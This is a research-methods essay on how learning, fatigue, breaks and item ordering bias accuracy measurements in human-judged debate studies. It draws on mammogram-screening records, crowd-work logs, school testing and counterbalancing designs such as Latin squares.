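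Delayed improvement of this kind would bias the 48-debate comparison. By their 25th debate, judges in the two-sitting group have slept once since their first debate, while those in the eight-sitting group have slept four times. One solution is to have everyone judge 24 debates a day for two days, so that the number of nights is the same for all. Each day's debates would be split into one sitting of 24, two of 12 or four of six, with an hour between sittings. An hour may not clear all the fatigue, however, and at nine minutes a debate, a day of four sittings with three one-hour breaks takes more than six and a half hours.

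Telling tones apart is a perceptual skill, very different from weighing arguments, so a debate team can't use these results to decide how many days to use. But the results are a reason not to assume that people learn the same amount from each item on every schedule.

### Forgetting, sleep and the hour of day

Splitting the same debates into shorter sittings over more days gives judges more nights in which to forget, so they keep less of their practice gain. Suppose each debate adds 0.02 to a judge's log-odds of being correct, and she loses a tenth of her accumulated practice gain each night. On the morning after the last sitting, judges would be 84% accurate after two sittings of 24 debates, 83% after four of 12, and 81% after eight of six. All of them learned the same amount from each debate, but a researcher who ignored forgetting would conclude that short sittings teach less.

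The gaps will be uneven, because eight daily sittings usually include a weekend, as they did in the tone experiment, and judges miss appointments. The researcher should record when each sitting began and ended, not just when it was planned. If the researcher randomly assigns some judges one-day gaps and others three-day gaps, the difference in their performance when they restart shows the net effect of two more days away, including both forgetting and any delayed learning. Gaps that lengthen because a judge is busy or bored don't give the same information, since her mood may also affect her accuracy.

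The effects of sleep are hard to separate from those of the time of day. In Blischke and Malangré's arm-movement experiments, half the participants practised in the morning and took a test 12 hours later, while the other half practised in the evening and took it after a night's sleep. Only the group that had slept took the test in the morning, so if people are quicker in the morning, that would look like a benefit of sleep. Short or regular sequences showed no overnight gain, though a general morning advantage should have appeared there too. An advantage limited to difficult sequences remains possible. Blischke and Malangré also note that researchers dispute whether sleep improves such skills at all.

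With gaps of 24 hours, each judge sleeps once between sittings and works at the same hour, so time of day can't produce a trend across sittings, but the results apply only to that hour. Randomly assigning some judges to mornings and others to afternoons within each cap makes the results more general. If a judge's hours must vary, researchers should draw them at random for each sitting so that they don't shift from mornings in the first week to evenings in the last. Time of day can also vary with the cap if sittings are scheduled for convenience. A sitting of 24 debates takes over three and a half hours and may fit only in the morning, while a sitting of six takes less than an hour and fits in after dinner.

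The airport records show why a statistical correction for the hour is a poor substitute. Between 6 and 8 in the evening, screeners in the longer-session group had about 19% lower odds of sending a bag for a search than in the early afternoon, and decisions were faster. Screeners may have been less careful in the evening, or passengers may have carried different baggage. A debate study can rule out a similar difference in material by assigning questions to hours at random.

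### What judges do between sittings

Each extra day gives judges another chance to drop out. If 3% of judges fail to return for each new sitting, 97% will finish two sittings, 91% will finish four, and 81% will finish eight. But fitting the work into less time may also drive people away. In *Effects of Frequency Discrimination Training on Tinnitus*, which reports two trials of listening exercises, people completed 92% to 95% of the prescribed training when ten hours were spread over four weeks, and 81% when they were spread over two. The differences among the five groups in those trials were not significant, so this is weak evidence.

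Judges can also learn about the task between sessions. A judge may read up on debating tactics, ask a colleague which debaters tend to lie, or find the story behind a question and read it herself. The eight-day group has more evenings for this than the two-day group, so its extra learning may not come from judging. Judges in different groups may also share advice, which would make the effect of the schedule look smaller than it is.

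Researchers can prevent some of this. If colleagues never have the same questions on the same day, they can't pass on answers, and they can't look up stories that aren't available online. If judges in the same office talk constantly, the researcher can assign whole offices to a cap, although this requires many offices. At the start of each sitting, judges can report whether they have discussed or read about the task since the last one. Their reports will be incomplete, but they can show whether judges on one schedule do this much more than judges on another.

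### Measuring the effect of a cap

Each sitting should open with a short block of, say, three debates that are new to the judge, drawn at random from a pool shared by all groups. Because the judge is rested during these blocks, her scores on them show her learning with little effect from fatigue. The blocks also show whether judges need a debate or so to warm up. The eight-sitting group provides eight of these measurements and the two-sitting group only two, so the equated final test, which everyone takes after the same gap, matters most for the longest sittings.

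Studies should measure accuracy at the end of a long sitting separately. If accuracy is eight points lower in the last six of 24 debates, the average for the whole sitting falls by only two points. They should compare those late debates with the same numbered debates judged by people who have recently had a break, as in the table at the start of this section.

Reports of tiredness are a poor basis for choosing a cap. In the 60-minute laboratory test, screeners who had no breaks reported more distress but were just as accurate. At the airport, those with the longer limit reported no more distress than the others and felt more engaged, possibly because they could decide when to stop. Fifteen of them answered a survey, and on average, they said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes and the ideal length was about 32 minutes. None of these answers shows when detection begins to decline.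 Such answers could be even more misleading when judges use an AI assistant, because a judge who has started to defer to the assistant has less to do and may feel better as a result.

Distress is still a good reason to offer breaks, for the judges' own sake and because unhappy judges leave. But a team that wants to know whether a longer cap reduces accuracy should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept. If it would accept a loss of at most two points, a result like the airport's could not justify the longer cap. The two averages there were nearly equal, but the interval around the difference extended more than four points either way.

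## Counterbalancing which item comes when

Session caps and breaks affect how tired a judge is by her thirtieth debate, but not how hard that debate is. Hard debates that come late can look like fatigue, and easy ones can look like learning. Counterbalancing fixes this by assigning debates to positions so that none is tied to early or late trials. It works even when nobody knows which debates are hard.

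Suppose a study has four blocks of ten debates. Judges who start with block A average 82% on it, and those who start with B, C or D average 76%, 72% or 66%. Practice and fatigue together add two points to whichever block comes second, three to the third and one to the fourth. If everyone works from A to D, accuracy goes from 82% to 78%, 75% and then 67%, which looks like steady fatigue. If everyone works from D to A, it goes from 66% to 74%, 79% and then 83%, which looks like steady learning.

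A Latin square is a grid in which each block appears once in every row and once in every column. Here each row represents a judge and each column represents a position.

| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 82% | B: 78% | C: 75% | D: 67% |
| 2 | B: 76% | C: 74% | D: 69% | A: 83% |
| 3 | C: 72% | D: 68% | A: 85% | B: 77% |
| 4 | D: 66% | A: 84% | B: 79% | C: 73% |
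| Average | 74% | 76% | 77% | 75% |

The averages for the second, third and fourth positions are two, three and one points higher than the average for the first. This is the true pattern, though no single judge's results show it. Every column contains all four blocks and all four judges, so differences in block difficulty and judge skill cancel when the averages are compared. They also cancel in average log-odds if difficulty and position add up in log-odds, as in the basic equation.

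The square removes bias but does not reduce noise. A judge who is right 75% of the time will score between about 60% and 90% on most sets of ten debates. Distinguishing 74% accuracy from 77% takes roughly 3,200 judgments in each position, so a real study would assign many judges to each row.

A balanced position curve is still the sum of learning and fatigue. The averages in the table fit judges who gain three points from every block while fatigue lowers their scores by nothing in the first block and by one, three and eight points in the next three. The averages fit equally well if judges gain two points, then one, then nothing, and tire only in the last block. Separating the two effects requires varying session lengths or breaks. A researcher who does this should use the full set of rows within each schedule, so that every group gets the same mix of difficulties at every position.

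### Choosing how to order the debates

With full randomisation, a computer shuffles the debates separately for each judge. This balances every feature of the debates on average, including unmeasured ones, but chance imbalances can remain in a small study. If eight judges each take the four blocks in random order, chance differences in difficulty between the first and last positions have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which is more than the largest position effect in the example. Shuffling all 40 debates individually reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 points between the first ten debates and the last ten, assuming the debates within a block are equally hard. Full randomisation therefore works well when each judge handles many short items, but less well when she handles a few long ones.

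A Latin square gives exact balance with only four judges. In the one in the table, however, each row is the row above shifted by one place, so block B comes immediately after block A in three of the four rows. If a blatant liar in A makes judges suspicious of everyone, that suspicion will mostly affect their judgments of B.

Williams designs, which the statistician E. J. Williams published in 1949, are Latin squares in which each block directly follows every other block equally often. For four blocks, one such design is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. The design needs as many orders as blocks if the number of blocks is even, and usually twice as many if it is odd, so five blocks take ten orders. It balances only the effect of the immediately preceding block, so suspicion that lasts for two blocks could still affect some blocks more than others.

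Simple reversal needs two orders, with half the judges working forwards through the list and half working backwards. The first and last positions then contain the same two blocks, so comparing them is fair, but comparing them with the middle positions is not, because those contain different blocks. Suppose the list runs A, D, C, B, with the hardest block second. Averaging the forward and backward judges' results at each position gives 79%, 71%, 72% and 80%. The one-point rise from first to last is correct, but the slump in the middle comes entirely from the difficulty of the blocks.

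When there are few judges and the debates are long, the best choice is a Williams design with four or six blocks and the debates shuffled within each block. The number of judges should be a multiple of the number of orders, and a replacement for anyone who quits should take the same row. If judge 4 in the table drops out, the averages for the first two positions become 77% and 73%, an apparent drop even though the true change is a gain. A regression that estimates each item's difficulty can correct some of this error, as a later section explains.

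### One question per story

Khan and colleagues never gave a judge two questions about the same story, because the first debate might reveal facts that help with the second. This rule and their other selection criteria left 200 usable questions.

Because of this rule, early and late results on the same question must come from different judges. Every judge in a Latin square works through all the blocks, so no story can appear in two of them. If a story has two good questions, the researcher can give one to half the judges in each row and the other to the rest. A study of 40 debates uses up a fifth of a 200-question pool for each judge, so a team with few judges can't keep running the study on the same people until the noise averages out.

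Khan and colleagues used a Latin-square method to assign each judge a protocol for each question, and shuffled the order of the questions for each judge. Their main test can therefore give a fair estimate of how accuracy changes with a question's position. With 953 judgments, the difference in accuracy between the first and second halves would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a change would need to be around seven points to show up reliably. Judges moved through the experiments in sequence, and the questions were shuffled only within each experiment, so the shuffling can't correct comparisons between experiments.

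Balancing items too strictly can create a trend in judges' answers. In consultancy, Khan and colleagues randomly chose each time whether the consultant would defend the right answer, instead of giving every judge an equal split of right and wrong answers. They worried that a judge who knew about the split and had agreed with the first several consultants would lean towards disagreeing with the rest.

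Suppose a judge knows that exactly five of her ten consultants are honest, and has correctly identified five honest ones among the first seven. She can then reject the last three without reading them. Her accuracy would rise towards the end of the set, which would look like learning. A researcher should therefore balance positions across judges but keep each judge's own sequence of right and wrong answers unpredictable. This left Khan and colleagues with uneven numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, so they calculated accuracy separately for each group and averaged the two.

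### Position effects in tests, surveys and annotation

School testing uses the same idea on a large scale. The 2006 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, divided its questions into 13 clusters and used 13 booklets of four clusters each, so that every cluster appeared once in each of the four positions. Debeer and Janssen (2013), in *Modeling Item-Position Effects Within an IRT Framework*, analysed data from that round and found that questions became harder when they came later, by an amount that varied between students. Students get no feedback during the test, so they probably learn little from it, and the decline suggests tiredness or fading effort. Any learning that did occur would offset part of the loss, making the true loss larger than the measured decline.

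Economists who run choice surveys ask people to pick between products or services many times over. These choices have no right answer, so researchers estimate how random people's answers are at each stage instead of how accurate. Published results point in different directions:

- Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and Fatigue During Choice Experiments*, compared postal and online surveys about high-speed internet service. Postal respondents stayed consistent throughout, while the quality of online respondents' answers declined.
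- Carlsson, Mørkbak and Olsen (2012), in *The First Time Is the Hardest*, studied a series of choices between chicken fillets and found order effects that they linked to learning.
- Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not Bored Yet*, examined several surveys and found no clear trend towards more random answers.

These differences are unsurprising if each curve is the sum of practice gains and fatigue. The same person could become less consistent during a dull online survey and more consistent during an unfamiliar one that she finds interesting. Consistency is also a weaker measure than accuracy, because a judge who always believes the more confident debater is perfectly consistent but often wrong.

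When workers label or rate items for researchers, their answers can depend on the previous item as well as on the item's position. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found in three datasets that a worker's answer depended partly on what had come just before. A judge might similarly be harsher on a mediocre argument after reading an excellent one. If all judges see the debates in the same order, this effect will distort judgments of the same debates every time, and estimates of their difficulty will be wrong. Varying the order spreads the effect across debates but does not remove it.

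### Two mammogram readers, opposite orders

English breast screening provided a very large test of reversal, though for a different purpose. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 30 to 50 women, at an average of two women a minute. Normally, both work through the batch in appointment order, so if their attention fades, both do their worst reading on the same women.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned a trial in which one of two readers would examine the same batch of mammograms in reverse order. The two readers would then perform best on different women's mammograms, so one would catch cancers the other missed. They would also disagree more often, and a third reader or a panel would settle these cases.

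Two readers went through each batch, each either forwards or backwards, and software randomly assigned the batch to one of the four possible combinations. Having both readers go backwards in some batches kept them blind to the comparison, because a reader who saw a reversed list couldn't tell whether her colleague was reading in the opposite order.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported results for 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches, read by 360 people at 46 centres. Opposite orders made no significant difference:

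| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

The researchers chose the sample size to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so an improvement that large is unlikely. It is not quite excluded, because readers did not follow the intended procedure for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which would reduce any measured benefit. At most centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres with systems designed to prevent this.

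Reversal can only help in this way if detection gets worse during a batch, and there was little sign that it did. In an exploratory analysis, the first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost identical at the first and fortieth cases, but the share of women the first reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. The software had reversed about half the batches, so differences between women seen earlier and later in the clinic's day are unlikely to explain the fall. Readers may have tired and become less willing to recall anyone, or they may have become better at recognising harmless features. The next section describes a later, closer study of time on task in the same data by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues.

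Reading backwards may also have been harder, and some readers said it was, because they had to reverse the paperwork too. Both groups contained equal amounts of backward reading, so comparing them could not reveal any harm from it. The 2014 plan therefore included a separate comparison of batches that both readers read forwards with batches that both read backwards. A debate study that changes the order of the work should likewise check whether the new order makes the work more awkward.

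If two people check the same AI answers, having them work in opposite orders takes almost no extra effort, but the screening result gives little reason to expect a benefit when batches take 20 to 30 minutes. That result applies less to judges who read nine-minute debates for several hours, since their accuracy may fall more over that time.

### A virtual-reality study with fixed positions

Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni (2025), in *Your Eyes Controlled the Game*, counterbalanced one part of their experiment and fixed another. They analysed data from 51 people who destroyed coloured cubes in virtual reality. The single task involved only the cubes, while in the dual task participants also added up numbers they heard. Either the participant's own ratings or a computer model using eye movements, pulse and skin response controlled how quickly the cubes appeared. Each person completed four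 conditions of eight one-minute levels, with five-minute breaks between conditions.

Szczepaniak and colleagues used four orders, in which each type of control occurred about equally often in every position, so practice and fatigue were unlikely to distort the comparison between the model and the participants. But the single task always came first and third, and the dual task second and fourth. The researchers chose this sequence so that people could get used to the game and the two tasks would be equally spaced.

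They measured performance as the share of cubes destroyed, weighted by difficulty. Between the first and second attempts, it rose by 0.224 on the single task (*d* = 0.87) and by 0.146 on the dual task (*d* = 0.53). They interpreted the steady improvement during the session as "a continuous learning effect rather than fatigue". The gains are good evidence that learning outweighed fatigue, but they don't rule out fatigue. Someone who gained 0.30 from practice and lost 0.08 to fatigue would show a net gain of 0.22, about the same as the single-task result.

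The smaller gain on the dual task has at least three possible explanations. People may have learned less while doing two things at once. Learning may have slowed during the session, so that people improved more between positions one and three than between positions two and four. Or people may have been most tired in the fourth position. Because everyone did the tasks in the same order, these explanations can't be separated using the data.

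Starting half the participants with the dual task would have helped separate the effects of task and position. A smaller gain for whichever task came second and fourth would be due to position, while a smaller gain for the dual task in both groups would be due to the task itself. A practice round for everyone could have provided the familiarity the researchers wanted. Even with these changes, a position effect could come from slower learning or greater fatigue.

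The fixed order also affects the comparison between the two tasks. Each dual-task block came right after a single-task block, so people had more practice by the time they reached it. If practice helped them overall, the experiment understated how much the extra arithmetic hurt their performance.

Finally, difficulty changed within each condition. Every condition began at the same moderate setting, and the game became slightly harder even after a rating of "Just Right". A score that gives credit for difficulty will therefore tend to rise from level to level even if the player's skill stays the same, as long as she keeps hitting most of the cubes. Comparing the first and second attempts largely avoids this problem because both began at the same setting. A debate study that gave successful judges increasingly hard debates would have the same problem. To measure a trend, it would need to include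 some debates of fixed difficulty at every position.

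## Work records with breaks that people chose themselves

Few experiments can follow people at work for months, but workplace software often records their work for that long. If a system stores the time of every decision, its log shows when each person started, paused and came back. A researcher can then compare the same worker's tenth and hundredth decisions after a break, and repeat the comparison thousands of times. The drawback is that workers choose their own breaks. They stop because they are tired, bored or finished, and those reasons may be related to how well they were working.

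Suppose a judge has as many good days as bad ones. On good days she is 80% accurate and decides 40 debates. On bad days she is 70% accurate and stops after 15. Her accuracy never changes within a day, but a plot of her accuracy against time on task shows 75% for the first 15 debates, which include both kinds of day, and 80% from the 16th onwards, which include only good days. The rise looks like warm-up or learning. Comparing her only with herself doesn't remove it, because her own days differ.

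### A year of mammograms

In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed the records of CO-OPS, the English breast-screening trial in which reversing one reader's case order made no difference to cancer detection. They examined how each expert's decisions changed with the number of cases read since her last break. The analysis covers 360 experts and 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 had a cancer that was found through symptoms within three years, which gives a count of missed cancers.

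The screening software presented women in lists, typically of about 35, but experts often went straight on to the next list. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore put each expert's decisions in order of time and started a new session after any gap of 20 minutes between decisions. They dropped the first case of every session, because they couldn't tell how long it had taken, and all cases after the 200th. They also dropped cases read out of order, since experts sometimes put difficult ones aside. Every case counted towards time on task, but only decisions made as the first reader counted towards performance, because second readers could often see the first reader's decision.

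Experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Their average time per woman also fell from 74 seconds to 55.

Cancer detection did not change significantly. The odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to odds about 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher. The records therefore rule out a collapse in detection over two or more hours of reading, but a modest loss remains possible.

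### Better reading or a stricter criterion

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy rose during a session. This is weak evidence that the readers improved, because accuracy can rise simply when readers become more reluctant to recall women. Only about one woman in a hundred has cancer, so a reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99% of the time, more often than the experts were.

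The paper explains the result in a similar way. It proposes that the criterion moved while *d′*, the ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue, stayed the same. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the share of cancers caught, which is a different quantity from *d′*.) The explanation borrows a model of visual search in which a reader inspects one area after another, decides whether each looks suspicious, and eventually stops looking. On this account, as a session goes on, experts stop looking sooner and require stronger evidence before recalling anyone.

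A constant *d′* is not quite consistent with a constant share of cancers caught, because experts wrongly recalled 4.7% of women without cancer in the first 30 cases of a working day but 3.5% after 90 cases. First readers caught roughly 73% of cancers overall. Under the usual model of two normal curves with equal spread, if only the criterion had shifted, the share caught would have fallen to between 68% and 69%. If the share stayed at 73%, *d′* must have risen by about 0.14. The interval for the share caught is wide enough to allow either.

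The paper describes how readers could adopt a stricter criterion and miss few additional cancers. About five in six of the first readers' recalls were false alarms. If experts begin a session by recalling women with the faintest signs, almost none of whom have cancer, dropping those recalls would miss few cancers. This would happen if the true curves differ from the textbook ones.

The experts' improvement during a session was warm-up rather than a practice gain, because it disappeared after a night away. Their recall rate returned to about 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more, and to 5% after at least eight hours. If they had been learning for good, each session would have opened near the rate at which the previous one closed. Reading time followed the same pattern. Short breaks produced only a partial reset, and an analysis that separated breaks by length found more false alarms after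 breaks of over 12 hours than after breaks of under an hour. These experts each read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so another 200 could teach them little.

Fatigue also fades with rest. A tired reader who hurried, searched less and let doubtful cases pass would show the same decline in recall rate and reading time, and the same reset after a break. The change is warm-up if nearly all the recalls the experts stopped making were false alarms, and fatigue if they included many cancers. Only the detection figures can distinguish the two, and they are the least precise in the study.

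### What each check removes

The trial had reversed the order of many lists, and recall rates and reading times fell in both orders, so differences between women at the top and bottom of a list do not explain the declines. Staff compiled the lists alphabetically by surname, so there is no obvious reason for such differences, but in a million records even a small one could change the shape of the curve. The reversal check covers only the first 60 cases of a list, so it provides little evidence about the long sessions that experts made by joining lists together.

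Experts who work for longer might differ from those who stop early. Every session contributes to the tenth position, but only long ones contribute to the 150th. If the quickest experts, with the lowest recall rates, worked the longest sessions, the curve would fall towards the end even if no expert's behaviour changed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions that reached a given minimum length, so every point up to that length came from the same sessions. Recall rates and reading times still fell. This method removes the effect of differences between experts and between one expert's good and bad days. For the judge above, it would leave only her 40-debate days, which form a flat line at 80%.

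The check can't show what would have happened if an expert who stopped after 50 cases had carried on, because it keeps only long sessions, in which the expert felt able to continue. The published version also covers only recall and speed, not cancer detection, where a vigilance decrement would matter most.

Requiring a minimum session length can even create a trend when people stop because of their mistakes. For example, a judge might learn the right answer after each debate, always be 80% accurate, and stop after two wrong verdicts in a row. A researcher who keeps only sessions of at least 20 debates drops every session in which the judge made two errors in a row during the first 19. In the remaining sessions, the judge averages about 85% over the first 19 debates and 80% after that, so her accuracy appears to decline without any fatigue. Mammogram readers were unlikely to stop for this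 reason, since they did not learn straight away whether a recall was right, but debate judges who get immediate feedback might.

Finally, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked whether the pattern depended on how long a gap had to be to count as a break. They tried cut-offs of 10, 60, 180 and 480 minutes. With a 60-minute cut-off, a half-hour lunch doesn't end the session, so the first case after lunch might count as the 101st rather than the first. The pattern held under every cut-off. But none of the cut-offs shows whether people rested during a gap, which could also have been a phone call or a meeting about another patient. The records contain 410 logins but only 360 distinct codes, and the researchers could not tell whether a code that appeared at two centres belonged to one person. If it did, that person might have spent a gap at one centre reading cases at the other.

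### The Norwegian records

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 mammogram readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. They counted a gap of 15 minutes as a break and adjusted for the radiologist, the hour and the day of the week. Between the 10th and the 200th case, true positives fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, and false positives fell from 5.4% to 3.9%.

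The table gives their adjusted results, with *d′* and the criterion *c* calculated from them. A higher *c* means more reluctance to call a mammogram suspicious.

| Case since the last break | Cancers caught | False alarms among healthy women | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The radiologists' results are almost exactly what a pure shift of criterion would produce. They told cancers from healthy breasts about as well at the 200th case as at the 10th, but they needed stronger evidence before judging a case to be cancer.

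The English and Norwegian papers give similar estimates of how much cancer detection falls as readers go on, although they seem to disagree about whether it falls at all. The Norwegian detection rate fell by about 10% between the 10th and 200th cases, and the English estimate implies a fall of about 7% over the same stretch. Norway had nearly three times as many readings, so a small decline was easier to distinguish from chance. Both sets of records are compatible with a small drop in cancers detected and a larger drop in false alarms.

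There may also be real differences between the two countries. English readers took a median of 36 seconds per woman, against 27 seconds at the 60th case in Norway. Backmann and colleagues estimate that 17% of the fall in true positives came through faster reading, and readers who start more slowly may have more time to spare. English first readers also found more cancers (7.4 per 1,000 women, against 4.2 per 1,000 readings in Norway), so the two groups may have been at different operating points, where the same shift of criterion causes readers to miss different numbers of cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues raise both possibilities and add that the women's risks and the intervals between screenings also differed.

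The order of the Norwegian cases was also less likely to be random. True positives occurred at a rate of 7.2 per 1,000 in the first three positions and 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. When a radiologist read a single case and then stopped, the rate was 47.7 per 1,000. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or first readers who saw a worrying mammogram sometimes alerted a colleague, who then read it at once. They therefore left the first three positions out of their models.

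Some imbalance may remain, because known cancers were still slightly more common in positions 4 to 16 than after position 66 (4.9 versus 4.5 per 1,000). Part of the fall in true positives could therefore reflect fewer cancers to find, or cancers that both radiologists missed. The study could not count these missed cancers because it lacked data on cancers found between screenings. Two radiologists normally read the same women in the same order, so they might well have tired at the same point. The main advantage of the English data is that they included cancers found later.

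*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an older English study, looked only at the start of sessions. It used four years of records from seven readers at one centre, covering more than 170,000 cases. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. This presumably means percentage points, since a relative difference that small would be hard to detect with seven readers. If so, the drop was much steeper than in the million-woman study. That later study left out the first case of each session and any case read out of turn, and either exclusion could explain some of the difference if readers at the 2012 study's centre began with the suspicious cases. The 2012 sample was too small to examine cancer detection, so the results cannot show whether the extra recalls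 were useful.

These results are more relevant to checking long runs of mostly correct AI answers than to judging debates. Over an afternoon, a checker whose criterion drifted in the same way would raise fewer false alarms and miss a few more errors, and her accuracy would probably go up.

### Steady averages and the people who leave

Crowd workers' records cover longer periods. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed people who labelled images on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of them for up to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy changed little between the beginning and the end of their time on the job:

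| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking others' answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Checkers' time per item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to 3.4. Hata and colleagues conclude that long-term workers do not suffer from fatigue.

The data support a narrower claim, that months of work did not wear people down on average. Hata and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of each worker's total tasks completed. This prevents dropout from changing the mix of workers, but it groups one worker's 50th task with another's 2,000th if both are halfway through, and it ignores when anyone last rested. A worker could tire every evening and recover every morning without the curve showing it. Early learning is also hard to see. Hata and colleagues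 noticed that many workers improved briefly over their first few tasks, but for someone who did 349 tasks, the median for image descriptions, those tasks all fall in the first 5% of the curve.

Accuracy scores also did not reflect a change in how people worked. Workers reused more of their own phrasing over time, and about 7% of those who described images came to rely on stock sentences that fitted almost any picture. These sentences were true, so they counted as correct. A judge could likewise fall into a routine, such as always choosing the side with more quotations, and keep the same score while reading less.

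Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment that shows selection among workers. They had 1,134 people check image descriptions and hid a few items with known answers in each task. To have their work accepted, some people had to get 96% of their last 30 hidden items right, and others 70%. Half could see their rating. Workers left rather than adjusting their accuracy to the standard. Of the 267 who faced the 96% standard and could see their rating, 200 stopped after falling below it.

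Luck must have played a part in who left. Under the 96% rule, two mistakes in 30 tasks put a worker below the line, and someone who is right 97% of the time will make at least two in about 23% of such runs. If she then quits, her record ends below her usual accuracy. A plot of accuracy over each worker's own time on the job would therefore dip at the end, as though people had tired just before leaving. The same resignations would tend to make a plot of accuracy against task number rise, because weaker workers dropped out.

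### Signs of learning and tiredness in the same session

Accuracy reflects both learning and fatigue, but some behaviours may respond mainly to one of them. Franklin, Han and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Cognitive Depletion in Novice NMR Analysts*, had 19 beginners play a puzzle game for up to three hours. The game simulated the analysis of nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which are graphs whose peaks help analysts identify the compounds in a sample. Observers noted 14 kinds of behaviour that might show mental exhaustion.

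Over the three hours, players fidgeted and changed posture more often, and showed more inattention, such as picking a badly fitting compound and not correcting the mistake. They used fewer inefficient strategies, such as searching by hand while ignoring the game's error display. Franklin and colleagues attribute the first trend to fatigue or failing concentration and the second to learning. This is reasonable and suggests that a debate study should count missed quotations separately from poor questions. But the observers recorded only 30 instances of inattention in the whole study. They also knew how long each person had been playing, so they may have been readier to see tiredness in the third hour.

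Players could take a break whenever they liked, and five never did. These five had a median score of 767,000 points, compared with 463,000 for the 14 who took breaks, and they chose harder puzzles. Players who were coping well had less reason to stop, and those who were enjoying the puzzles may have chosen harder ones, so the difference in scores doesn't show that breaks lower them.

Comparing the same person before and after a break has a related problem. Players fidgeted, hesitated and gave up on puzzles more in the ten minutes before a break than in the ten minutes after it. But if people stop when they feel at their worst, they will usually look better a little later whether or not they rest. A study could separate the effect of rest from this improvement by delaying some breaks at random. When a judge asked to stop, the software would either let her go or ask her to judge two more debates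 first. The researcher would then compare judges who had rested with judges who had asked to rest but had not yet done so.

### When a timetable sets the hour

School records can avoid the problem of self-chosen breaks because pupils don't control their timetables. *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan, 2016) used about two million national tests taken in Danish state schools over four school years. The time of each test depended on the class schedule and on when a computer room was free. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day and rose by 1.7% of a standard deviation after a break of 20 to 30 minutes.

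These effects are tiny. Five hours without a break would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The weakest pupils had a larger hourly loss (1.3%) and gained more from a break (2.7%), while the strongest gained nothing from breaks. The results were similar when Sievertsen and colleagues compared each pupil's scores only with that pupil's own scores in other years, so they are unlikely to be explained by schools giving weaker classes the later slots.

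Scores fell through the day but recovered around 10 o'clock and again around noon, when most schools had just had a break. A slow daily rhythm in alertness would not produce two such jumps. But pupils also ate and ran about during breaks, so rest may not explain the whole recovery. The researchers also inferred most of the break times from a survey of a sample of schools, of which 95 replied. On Many Co-Authors' page *Cognitive Fatigue Influences Students' Performance On Standardized Tests*, which documents where the paper's data came from, Sievertsen states that he alone had access to the data and that Francesca Gino took no part in the analysis.

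The Danish study measures tiredness from the school day, not from the test. Students' scores may not fall during a single long exam. *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue* compared scores on the first 50 and second 50 questions of three university exams, which took students about two hours each. Scores stayed level on two exams and rose from 74% to 79% on the other. Unless the order of the questions varied, an easier second half would explain that rise just as well as warm-up.

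Online practice shows the opposite pattern. *Model of Cognitive Dynamics Predicts Performance on Standardized Tests* (Hodas, 2018) reports that people answering practice questions became less accurate as a session went on, learned less from the questions, and recovered after long breaks. These people could stop when they liked, so if tired people tended to leave, the decline would have been steeper had everyone been made to continue. The fall in learning is consistent with the earlier assumption that tired judges learn less from each debate.

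### Why learning is harder to find than fatigue

In a work log, time on task returns to zero hundreds of times while cumulative experience keeps growing. This makes work logs good for measuring fatigue, at least in people who are free to stop. They are especially useful with experts such as the mammogram readers, who have little left to learn, so any change during a session is fatigue, warm-up or a shift of criterion. But because these experts have so little left to learn, their records are useless for studying how people learn the job.

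Records of beginners contain more learning, but equipment and instructions change over the same months, and weaker workers may leave. Comparing the first few items after each long break across months would at least remove most of the fatigue, but it could still mislead. In the Norwegian records, readers apparently read suspicious cases first, and a change in that habit would have looked like a change in skill.

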